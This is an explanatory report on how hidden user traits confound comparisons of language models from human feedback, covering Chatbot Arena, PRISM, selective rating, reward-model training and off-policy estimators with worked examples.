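# Comparing language models from human feedback when hidden user traits drive both model choice and ratings: off-policy estimation and proxy variables

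## Why can users' ratings put the wrong language model first?

Large language models are programs that write text in response to a prompt, and people often compare them by asking users to judge their answers. Users may rate an assistant's answer with a thumbs-up button or on a five-point scale, or choose the better of two answers shown side by side on a research site. Developers train models on this human feedback, and buyers treat it as evidence about which model is best. Much of it is observational, meaning that it comes from ordinary use, in which people choose a model themselves and then rate its answers, rather than from an experiment that assigns models to users.

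The average rating in an observational log measures how satisfied a model's own users are, not how satisfied everyone would be with that model. Models can rank in opposite orders on these two measures. Estimating the second from the first is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen under a different choice. Researchers call it off-policy evaluation when the data come from one way of choosing and the question concerns another.

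### Ratings and votes

In the simplest form of feedback, one user rates one output with a number, which can be rescaled to run from 0 (dissatisfied) to 1 (satisfied). The known weakness of such ratings is that people use scales differently. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave this as their reason for collecting votes instead in *Chatbot Arena*. On their public website, a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

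The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model m a strength ξ(m) and sets

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(m′) − ξ(m))).

Two models of equal strength have even odds of winning. A lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) points out that fitting the strengths to votes is an ordinary logistic regression, and that the World Chess Federation ranks its players with the same model. Only differences between strengths matter, so a strict user who takes the same amount off both answers doesn't distort the comparison.

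Users' strictness does vary in practice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes (17.1% on average) rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It also rose within individual voters, as far as network addresses can track a person, and voters who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. In the 2024 data, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

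When people choose their own assistants, the log usually holds only absolute ratings, and the users of one assistant differ from those of another. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users. Anthropic's Claude was the main assistant for 7% of them but was used for a third of the coding tasks. Its main users were 33 years old on average, compared with 38 for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 42 for Google's Gemini. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who knew it but didn't use it. Zou says the survey cannot settle whether use raises trust or trusting people adopt the product.

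Satisfaction scores have the same ambiguity. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while people who came to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. That gap is wider than the one between the best- and worst-rated of the seven assistants in the survey (3.80 and 2.95). Its size is uncertain, because only 39 people had come to ChatGPT from another assistant and the sample came largely from technology forums. But ChatGPT's overall score of 3.78 still depends on the mix of the two groups. With equal numbers of each, the same product would have scored 3.49.

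### What a rating would have been

In causal inference, Y(a) denotes the rating a user would give if model a had answered, whether or not it did. With two models, every user has two of these potential outcomes, Y(A) and Y(B), but the log contains only the one for the model the user chose. The *average model value*, E[Y(a)], is the average rating model a would get if everyone in the target population used it. The raw average in the log, E[Y | a], includes only the people who did use it.

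A program can also choose the model. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, which sends each query to one of several models. If it sends the hard queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the log merely because its queries were harder.

A second target is the *value for a given prompt*, E[Y(a) | X = x], where X is the prompt. It is used to choose a model for one request, while the average model value is used to choose a single model for everybody. These choices can differ. Suppose model A would average 0.75 on summaries and 0.45 on code, and model B would average 0.65 and 0.75. If both tasks are equally common, B has the higher average value (0.70 against 0.60), but A is still the better choice for a summary. The average model value is the mean of the prompt-level values over the population's prompts,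 so it depends on which population is used. In Zou's survey, reweighting the same answers to represent all adults instead of AI users lowered ChatGPT's share of main users from 58% to 52%.

### The causal graph

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, set out the situation as a graph of five variables, in which an arrow means direct influence:

- X, the prompt and whatever other recorded input the model receives;
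- U, the hidden trait, an unrecorded property of the user or the task, such as strictness, expertise, taste or difficulty;
- A, the model chosen (with two candidates, its values are model A and model B);
- M, the output;
- Y, the rating.

The prompt and the chosen model produce the output, and the output leads to the rating. Ratings can mislead when a hidden factor U affects both the choice of model (U → A) and the rating (U → Y). Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and rates its summaries highly. In their coding example, the difficulty of a repository affects both which assistant the developer chooses and whether the patch works.

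The graph also makes two assumptions by omitting arrows. It has no arrow from U to M because a model that sees only the prompt cannot respond to an unrecorded trait of the user. This is reasonable for a single exchange with a model that has no memory of the user, but it fails over several rounds, when the user's reactions influence later responses. The graph also has no direct arrow from A to Y because it assumes the model affects the rating only through what it writes. A user who rates the brand as well as the text would break this assumption, which is one reason to hide the models' names until after the vote.

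The route A ← U → Y is a *backdoor path*, meaning a path between choice and outcome that begins with an arrow into the choice. It can make model choice and ratings correlate for reasons unrelated to the quality of the output. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, give the standard formal condition. There is no confounding, given a set of variables S, if Y(a) is independent of A among people with the same S. This means that once S is known, a person's choice of model doesn't help predict how that person would rate any model. They explain that the older practice of calling any variable that correlates with both choice and outcome a confounder does not work, because adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none.

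### A reversed ranking, step by step

Half of a population is strict (U = 1) and half is lenient (U = 0). Strict users choose model B with probability 0.8, lenient users with probability 0.2. Model A satisfies 0.8 of lenient users and 0.4 of strict ones. Model B satisfies 0.9 and 0.5. So B is better by 0.1 for both kinds of user, and the average model values follow directly:

E[Y(A)] = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

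E[Y(B)] = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Now let 1,000 of these people choose for themselves. On average, the log fills up like this:

| | Chose A | Satisfied with A | Chose B | Satisfied with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lenient users | 400 | 320 | 100 | 90 |
| 500 strict users | 100 | 40 | 400 | 200 |
| All 1,000 users | 500 | 360 | 500 | 290 |

The first two rows are invisible to an analyst who does not know U. Only the last one remains, and it gives A an average of 360/500 = 0.72 and B an average of 290/500 = 0.58. The same numbers come from the mix of users behind each model. Strict users make up 20% of A's users and 80% of B's, so

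E[Y | A] = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

E[Y | B] = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

B is the better model, but its average rating in the log is 0.14 lower than A's. B's real advantage contributes +0.10 to this gap. The difference in users contributes −0.24, because B's share of strict users is 0.6 higher than A's and strict users rate either model 0.4 lower than lenient users do. Weaker sorting can also reverse the ranking. If strict users choose B with probability p and lenient users choose it with probability 1 − p, A ranks first in the log once p exceeds 0.625.

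This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups of a confounding variable. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), the paradox was named in 1972 for a 1951 paper by Edward H. Simpson.

Confounding can also distort the scores without changing the models' ranking. Suppose each user has a favourite of the two models, half the population favours each, and people are satisfied with their favourite with probability 0.9 and with the other model with probability 0.5. If 80% choose their favourite, both models average 0.82 in the log, though either would average only 0.70 if everyone had to use it. The 0.82 is accurate for current customers but wrong for a company about to move all of its staff to one model.

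### Why more ratings do not help

A larger log reduces random error but not the bias from hidden user traits. With the 1,000 ratings above, a 95% confidence interval for B's lead over A runs from roughly −0.20 to −0.08. With a million ratings, it runs from −0.142 to −0.138. The larger sample makes the estimate look more certain, but both intervals exclude the true lead of +0.10.

A second population, with no strict or lenient users, would produce the same log in the long run. Its users pick a model by tossing a coin, and A satisfies 72% of all users while B satisfies 58%. Each model therefore gets half the ratings, with averages of 0.72 for A and 0.58 for B, as in the first population. But A is the better model here, whereas B is better in the first population, and no analysis of models and ratings alone can tell which population produced the log.

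The missing property is called *identification*. A quantity is identified when unlimited data of the given kind, plus stated assumptions, would determine it. Frauen and colleagues treat identification separately from estimation, which concerns how well we can approximate an identified quantity from a finite sample. The standard way to identify average model value requires three assumptions.

One assumption is *consistency*, which means that the recorded rating is the potential outcome for the model named in the log. This fails if a vendor changes the model behind a product name partway through the log.

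Another is the absence of unmeasured confounding, the condition from VanderWeele and Shpitser with S limited to what the log records. Had the log recorded U, the repair would be easy:

E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y | a, u] P(u), summed over the values u of the trait.

The analyst would take each model's average among lenient and among strict users, weight both groups by their share of the population instead of their share of the model's users, and recover 0.60 and 0.70. Standard off-policy estimators make versions of this correction for recorded variables. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) stress in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* that the data cannot verify that the recorded variables are enough without another untestable assumption.

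The remaining assumption is *overlap*, or positivity, which means that every kind of user or prompt has some chance of being paired with every model in the comparison. The example satisfies it, since even the rarer choices have probability 0.2. If strict users always chose B, the log would contain no strict user's rating of A. An analyst could not then estimate the 0.4 from the log, even with U recorded, and any figure used in its place would be an extrapolation from other users' ratings.

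### Confounding, differing preferences and biased raters

People discussing human feedback tend to conflate three separate problems. A useful way to separate them is to ask what would happen if an experimenter assigned the models at random.

Assigning models by coin flip would remove the confounding. Users would be just as strict, but their strictness would no longer affect which model they used. Strict users would make up half of each model's users, and the average ratings would be 0.60 and 0.70, apart from chance variation.

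Randomization can remove confounding, but users' preferences will still differ. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates this with medical experts, who ask about niche topics and so receive answers full of jargon, which they also like more than lay users do. Their expertise is a confounder because it affects both the answers they see, through their prompts, and how they judge those answers. If prompts are assigned at random, expertise no longer confounds, but experts and lay users still disagree. An average over both groups is then correct, but may suit neither group.

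Votes can favour the wrong answer even when users don't choose their own model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but isn't an input to the model trained on it. They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users vote down information about a grant for poor students. Suppose four in five users rate an answer without the grant slightly higher (0.6 against 0.5), while the fifth, who needs the money, rates the answer with it far higher (0.9 against 0.1). Mentioning the grant gives higher average satisfaction, 0.58 against 0.50, but loses the vote 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another alternative, which doesn't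 account for how strongly anyone cares.

Rater bias is a fault in the rating itself, so assigning models to users at random does not remove it. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favours long responses. Even with perfect randomization, this judge gives the wordier model an advantage that may not reflect its users' experience. Whether a preference counts as bias depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. A user's honest liking for long answers belongs in the result if the aim is to measure satisfaction, but it is an error if the aim is to measure correctness.

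Strictness sits awkwardly between these categories, and a formula helps to place it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a rating model from psychometrics in which the log-odds of giving the next higher score equal

θ − ρ − δ − τ,

where θ is the quality of the text, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the criterion and τ the height of that particular step on the scale. A strict rater is one with a large ρ. The term has no reference to which model wrote the text, so severity spread evenly over the models makes every score lower and favours none. It becomes a confounder only when it lines up with model choice.

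Dates can produce that alignment even when users don't choose their models. Chen and colleagues estimate that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rose 17.8 percentage points between May 2023 and August 2024. Anyone who compared one model's 2023 ratings with a rival's 2024 ratings would blame the rival for the change in the voters. Logs record dates, so an analyst can compare ratings from the same month, but they seldom record how strict users are.

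### Proxies and surrogates

Even when a log doesn't record the hidden trait, it may contain a *proxy*, a measured variable that carries information about the trait. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues give the example of HIV treatment. Doctors decide whom to treat partly from a blood count of CD4 immune cells, but the count is an error-prone snapshot of the patient's immune system, whose state drives the disease. In a language model log, proxies might include the user's past ratings of other products or the vocabulary of the prompt. Using a proxy as though it were the trait generally leaves some of the bias, so proxies need their own methods.

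A *surrogate* stands in for the outcome. For example, an automated judge's score replaces a rating that nobody collected. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses both surrogates and proxies to estimate the effect of job training on long-term earnings. Employment soon after the programme is the surrogate for later earnings. Test scores from before the programme are a proxy for ability, which affects both early employment and later earnings. Because ability is hidden, an estimate based on the surrogate alone can be biased, and the paper uses the proxies to correct that bias.

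The literature uses "proxy" and "surrogate" inconsistently. VanderWeele and Shpitser use "surrogate confounder" for a variable that reduces confounding bias without eliminating it, which is close to a proxy in this report's terms. Frauen and colleagues discuss whether a judge's score is a valid "proxy" for the desired outcome, which would be a surrogate here. The variable's role matters more than its name. A judge that reproduced every logged rating exactly would be a perfect surrogate for those ratings, but averaging its scores over the log would still put model A at 0.72 and model B at 0.58.

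## Which human-feedback data are confounded by users' traits?

Whether hidden traits distort a comparison of models depends mainly on who or what picked the model for each prompt. It also depends on what users see and which users leave a rating.

The table sorts the main sources of feedback by these points. Arena is the current name of Chatbot Arena, the voting site described above. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presented PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models.

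| Source | What picks the model | What the user sees | Comparison that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, Battle mode | A random draw of two models | Two anonymous answers | Between models, for Arena's visitors |
| Arena, Agent Mode | A random draw of one model per session | One anonymous agent at work | Between models, for Agent Mode's users |
| PRISM, first turn | The study's software | Up to four answers to one prompt | Between models, for the participants |
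| PRISM, later turns | The participant's own first ratings | Two answers from the same model | Between answers of one model |
| Direct chat, most public chat logs | The user | One answer from a known model | None without adjustment |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a product | The user, or the product's default | One answer in a branded product | None without adjustment |
| Router logs | A program that reads the query | One answer | Between models on similar queries, if the log holds all the router used |
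| Merge rates of coding agents | The developer or employer | A proposed change to the code | None without adjustment |

### Random draws on Arena

Battle mode is the blind two-model vote described above. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings, and the site draws new models after every vote, even within the same chat.

Arena does not draw models quite uniformly. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, gives public models roughly equal chances but allows extra sampling of new and leading ones. The later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps a general allowance for adjustments. Both versions require at least one public model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles. Arena reweights the votes to correct for unequal sampling. These rules favour some models, but they don't depend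 on who the visitor is, so they don't create confounding by user traits.

Visitors write their own prompts, which might seem to bring the problem back. A doctor may ask harder questions than other visitors and also judge the answers more harshly. But the draw ignores both the doctor and the question, so every model gets its share of doctors and of hard questions. In symbols, if A is independent of the prompt X and the hidden trait U together, then

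E[Y | a] = Σ E[Y | a, x, u] P(x, u) = E[Y(a)], summed over prompts x and traits u.

The weights P(x, u) are the same for every model. If the log came from users who chose their own models, the weights would be P(x, u | a), which vary by model. The same reasoning applies to the share of votes that one model wins against another.

The weights still reflect who uses the site and what they ask. In the earlier example, model A led by 0.10 on summaries and model B by 0.30 on code. If a share s of the prompts concern code, B's overall lead is 0.40s − 0.10. B correctly ranks first on a site where half the prompts concern code, but an office where code is a tenth of the work would be better off with A, by 0.06.

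Model rankings differ between datasets and between groups of raters. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM and to Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. PRISM's conversations lean towards values and controversy, while Arena's lean towards tasks and code. PRISM also paid its participants, whereas Arena relies on unpaid volunteers. Within PRISM, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among Africans.

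In Arena's Direct mode, users chat with a model they have picked. Since March 2026, the site has converted 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the votes began to count on 12 May. These battles have changed Arena's mix of prompts by adding longer and harder ones, with more coding and instruction following.

They are also partly confounded by the user's earlier choice of model. The two competing models are chosen at random, but they continue a conversation written with a model the user had picked. Arena found that a model has an advantage when its own company's model wrote the earlier turns, so a company that many Direct users favour would gain votes from its popularity. Arena added a term for this advantage to its Bradley-Terry fit, along with one for a bias towards the answer on the left. The first term can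 remove the average advantage, but it can't show whether the cause is users' taste for that company's style or the ease with which a model continues text like its own.

In Agent Mode, which handles longer tasks such as building a website, Arena sends each session to one randomly chosen model instead of a pair, and never discloses which. It scores what happened, for example whether the user confirmed that the task was done. Arena treats this as a randomized trial, with 128,244 sessions in one sample week, and reports each model's effect relative to the average model. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a similar design for ordinary chat, in which two models each prepare an answer and the user sees and rates only one, chosen at random.

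The drift in strictness that Chen and colleagues found can bias single ratings, but not battles. In Agent Mode, for example, a model that joined in October has no sessions from June. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. Arena also notes that the system may switch models mid-session when a response is likely to fail. Analysts can keep the groups comparable by counting these sessions under the model first drawn. Dropping them would make the models that fail most look better than they are.

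### PRISM's first and later turns

PRISM combines both kinds of assignment in one conversation. A participant writes an opening prompt and rates up to four models' answers on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, and Kirk and colleagues treat the unseen ones as missing at random. On that assumption, the first turn supports a fair comparison between models. The comparison is also strong because the same person rates several answers to the same prompt, so the rater's strictness largely cancels out. There is a small departure from the missing-at-random assumption because the software dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds.

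After the first turn, the software continues with the participant's highest-rated model, and each further message brings two answers from it. A model's average in these turns therefore covers only people who had already rated it highest. The same selection inflated both models' scores to 0.82 in the earlier example. These later turns make up about 70% of PRISM's 27,172 rated exchanges, so an analyst who pools all turns is mostly averaging ratings that people gave to their favourite model.

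Comparisons between groups of people can also be confounded, even when models are assigned at random. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask about aliens more than women do, and GPT-4 knows little about the subject. Men would then rate GPT-4 lower than women would, even if both would give the same answer the same rating. To limit this confounding, the researchers used a subset of 6,669 conversations in which each participant contributed equally to three types of conversation: unguided, about values and about controversies.

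### Logs of models that somebody picked

Arena doesn't collect votes in Direct mode. In its Side by Side mode, users choose both models and see their names, and Arena leaves those votes out of the public rankings. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are large public collections of real chatbot conversations, and many of their users chose the model themselves. LMSYS-Chat-1M also includes conversations from anonymous battles. Only the battles could support an unadjusted comparison, provided an analyst can separate them from the other conversations.

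A person who presses thumbs-up in Claude has chosen Claude over its rivals, and may also have chosen one of several Claude models for the task. Comparing thumbs ratings across products therefore partly reflects who chose each product, and comparing models within one product partly reflects who chose each model and for which tasks.

Router logs are less likely to be confounded, because a program chooses the model. If the log records every input the router used, a hidden trait can affect the choice only through recorded variables, and standard estimators can adjust for those. This condition fails if the router also uses unlogged information, such as the user's subscription tier, or if dissatisfied users can switch models by hand. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for this adjustment.

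Coding agents are often compared by merge rate, the share of an agent's proposed changes that a project accepts. This measure records a decision with consequences instead of an opinion, but it can still be confounded because developers choose the agent, the task and the project. Jin and Syrgkanis note that a developer's familiarity with the code can affect both the choice of assistant and the success of its patch. Working habits can also affect the merge rate. Suppose the users of one agent check its work privately and submit only what they like, while another agent submits everything immediately. The first agent will have the higher merge rate even if the two write equally good code.

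### Who leaves a rating

Users choose whether to rate an answer as well as which model to use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, warns that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may over-represent interactions that went very well or very badly. Frauen and colleagues note that annotators may skip difficult or long examples.

A little arithmetic shows what can go wrong. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy users, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Among the ratings, the odds of a thumbs-up are

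(q / (1 − q)) × (r₊ / r₋).

Selective rating distorts every score but keeps the ranking if r₊/r₋ is the same for all models. The ranking can reverse if the ratio differs between models. Suppose model A satisfies 80% of its users, but the dissatisfied ones are four times as likely as the satisfied ones to leave a rating. Only 50% of A's ratings are then thumbs-up. If model B satisfies 70% of its users, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, B gets 70% thumbs-up and appears far better than A.

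The counts aren't enough to detect the problem, because they provide two numbers and there are three unknowns (q and the two response rates). For example, 20 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from 1,000 answers fit q = 0.5 with everyone responding 4% of the time. They also fit q = 0.8 with response rates of 2.5% among users who liked the answer and 10% among those who didn't.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports this obstacle in a simulation. The paper takes UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, treats GPT-4's scores of the answers as the truth, and simulates users who respond selectively. At selection ratios from 1:1 to 30:1, the plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's correction groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each group, and weights the groups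 by their share of all traffic. The corrected estimate still missed by 22 to 33 points with only vague assumptions about response rates, and by 4 to 13 points with informative ones.

In the 20-and-20 example, the same counts fit a response ratio of 1 and a ratio of 4. This suggests that an operator can't read the needed information off every feedback channel, although Morandi and Viswanathan write that any channel provides it. The improvement therefore depends on the operator having correct beliefs about silent users. Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a live deployment where the ratings implied 34% quality and the recovered figure was 83%, but that comes from their own earlier filing on the method.

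Assigning models at random does not prevent selective rating, because users decide whether to rate after they see the answer. Arena fixed a related problem in Agent Mode in September 2026. Its steerability score had covered only the turns right after a user corrected the agent. Arena explained that an agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, while one that was right the first time earned no credit. Arena assigned the models at random, but their behaviour determined which turns were scored. The score now covers every turn Arena can judge.

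### Reward models and the prompts people write

Developers often use human feedback to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then use its predictions to train a language model. Predicting these preferences is harder than ranking models on a leaderboard because the reward model has to score particular answers to particular prompts, including new ones, and nobody assigned the prompts at random.

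Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this precise by treating the prompt and both answers together as the thing assigned to a user. Random model pairs randomize the answers to a given prompt but leave the prompt itself to the user. A reward model trained on the votes therefore learns

P(y beats y′ | x) = Σ P(y beats y′ | x, c) P(c | x), summed over user types c,

where P(c | x) is the share of each type among the people who write prompt x. Suppose, in their example of medical experts who like jargon, that experts write 90% of the questions about a certain drug and prefer the technical answer with probability 0.8, while lay users prefer it with probability 0.3. The reward model learns 0.75. If 70% of the people who later read such answers are lay users, the right figure is 0.45, and the plain answer should win. The leaderboard from the same votes would still be correct for the site's visitors.

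Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The first group wrote requests for assistance, and the second wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for how each pair of answers would be judged under the other objective. These labels make it possible to build training sets with any alignment ρ, the probability that a prompt's type matches the objective of the person judging it. Prompt type and objective are unrelated at ρ = 0.5 and always match at ρ = 1.0, as in the original data.

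They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons each. All three received the user's objective and the same fixed numerical summaries of the text, which the language model Llama-3-8B produced.

- The *base* model feeds the text summary and the objective into one network.
- The *multihead* model first computes a shared representation of the text without seeing the objective, then passes it to a separate predictor for each objective.
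- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation, and training pushes the representation to make that guess fail. The aim is to strip out the prompt's type while keeping what affects preferences.

The table gives their accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. "Mismatched" means the prompt type and objective differ.

| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
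|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

At full alignment (ρ = 1.0), all three models fall just below 55% on mismatched examples, and the adversarial model does worst. It helps while some mismatched examples remain in training, beating the base model by three points at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1.0, overlap fails because the data contain no helpfulness judgments of provocative prompts, and the architecture can't make up for that. The matched columns are more worrying in practice, because accuracy there rises with the confounding. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out data from the same source would see it improve while it gets worse on mismatched examples.

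The experiment is easier than real life in one respect, because the models were given each user's objective, which is hidden in ordinary feedback. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this the open problem. They suggest asking users to explain their votes, or inferring objectives from demographics and past interactions, which would make those records proxies.

Their second experiment shows that correlated text features can cause a similar problem even when users don't differ. They defined a reward from two UltraFeedback scores, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters, and varied the correlation between the scores in the training data. On test pairs where the two scores favored different responses, accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 57.8% at a correlation of 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

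### Logged and randomized data side by side

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) studies the effects of companies training models on their own historical records. The first test used a question-and-answer site for academics, where answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Traffic seems to be the reason, since questions show the same pattern and page views rise and fall with the scores. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the result. A model trained to imitate the answers began with "Happy" 13.7% of the time, about one day in seven, while a model trained to prefer higher-scored answers did so 21.2% of the time. The second model learned to favor the greeting, which added nothing to quality, because it coincided with busy days.

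The second test's benchmark comes from experiments in which the news site Upworthy showed different headlines for the same story to random groups of readers. Loghmani trained one model on the full experiments and another on a simulated log that kept only one headline and its click rate from each experiment. Both models were then tested on picking the better headline in unseen experiments. The model trained on the full experiments had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, and the one trained on the log had 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

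Confounding probably explains only part of that gap. The log contained about 26% as many headlines, and its model learned to predict click rates instead of comparing pairs. But the log did mislead the model in one identifiable way, because click rates varied from month to month with the audience and the news, and the model partly learned this variation. As with HH-RLHF, validation on confounded data was also misleading. Tuning the model on held-out log data selected a complexity penalty of 18,000, whereas 50,000 worked best on the real experiments.

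Loghmani also proposes a correction, DeconfoundLM, which estimates the effect of a recorded confounder and subtracts it from the outcome before training. The estimate uses an instrumental variable, which shifts the confounder but does not otherwise affect the outcome. In a simulation with sports headlines, the outcome was the headline's positive sentiment plus 0.1 times the team's popularity, plus noise. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, so the observed outcome fell by 0.05 per unit (1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05), which hid the benefit of sentiment. Training on the raw outcome produced headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above the untrained model's 0.45. Giving the model popularity as an extra input raised this to 0.52 at best, while DeconfoundLM reached 0.85. However, the simulation recorded popularity exactly, so this result is little evidence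 that the method would correct for unrecorded traits.

A more direct test would compare ratings of the same language models from people who picked them and people who were assigned them at random. No such comparison seems to be public. Arena comes close, because it collects votes on pairs that users choose in Side by Side and on random pairs in Battle mode. However, only Side by Side shows the models' names before the vote, so a difference between the two rankings would combine the effect of brands with the effect of who chose which model.

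## What do standard off-policy estimators correct, and what do they miss?

When users choose their own language model, the log usually contains at least the prompt, and often the date, the user's country or the subscription plan. Off-policy estimators use these variables to adjust for differences between the users who choose each model. The three standard estimators respond differently to a badly fitted statistical model, but they all leave the same error if the log lacks a trait that affects both choice and rating.

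### The direct method, weighting and their combination

Suppose a log holds n ratings, and rating i comes with recorded variables xᵢ, a chosen model aᵢ and a score yᵢ.

The *direct method* fits a function r̂(x, a) that predicts how people with recorded variables x rate model a. It then averages the predictions for model a over everyone in the log, including the people who used another model:

V_DM(a) = (1/n) Σ r̂(xᵢ, a)

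*Inverse propensity weighting* models the choice instead of the rating. The propensity ê(a | x) is the estimated chance that a person with recorded variables x picks model a, and each rating of a counts in inverse proportion to it:

V_IPW(a) = (1/n) Σ 1{aᵢ = a} yᵢ / ê(a | xᵢ)

Here 1{aᵢ = a} equals 1 for people who chose model a and 0 for everyone else. Someone who had a 20% chance of choosing model a counts five times, which makes up for the four similar people who chose something else.

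The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors:

V_DR(a) = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, a) + 1{aᵢ = a} (yᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, a)) / ê(a | xᵢ) ]

Suppose the earlier log of 500 lenient and 500 strict users had recorded who was strict. Lenient users chose model A with probability 0.8, so each of their ratings of A gets a weight of 1.25. Strict users chose A with probability 0.2, so each of theirs gets a weight of 5. For B, the two weights are reversed. The weighted estimates are (320 × 1.25 + 40 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.60 for A and (90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.70 for B, which are the true values.

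The doubly robust estimator works if either its rating model or its propensity model is right. If the rating model is right, its prediction errors average zero for every kind of user, so the correction also averages zero, even with wrong weights. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors add up to the rating model's average error over the whole population, and the correction removes it. For example, a crude rating model might predict 0.72 for every user of A. It would then predict 288 satisfied lenient users where there were 320, and 72 satisfied strict users where there were 40. The correction is (32 × 1.25 − 32 × 5) / 1,000 = −0.12, which lowers the estimate from 0.72 to 0.60.

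Model A's true value is 0.60. The table shows how the long-run estimate of that value depends on which of the two models accounts for strictness.

| Rating model | Choice model | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses strictness | Uses strictness | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ignores strictness | Uses strictness | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uses strictness | Ignores strictness | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
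| Ignores strictness | Ignores strictness | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In a large sample, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average over users of

(r̂ − r) × (1 − e / ê),

where r and e are the true average rating and the true propensity. The two errors multiply, so if each model is off by about 10%, the result is off by about 1%. This makes the estimator attractive even when neither model is exactly right.

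### Judging a new model by an old model's ratings

Two papers from 2024 took the first steps with these estimators on language models, and they set themselves a harder task than comparing two logged models. They asked how a new model would do with the people who had rated an old one, without collecting new ratings. The action is then the text itself instead of the choice of a model. Let p_old(m | x) be the chance that the old model answers prompt x with text m, and p_new(m | x) the same chance for the new model. Each old rating gets the weight

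w(m) = p_new(m | x) / p_old(m | x),

so texts that the new model is more likely to write count for more.

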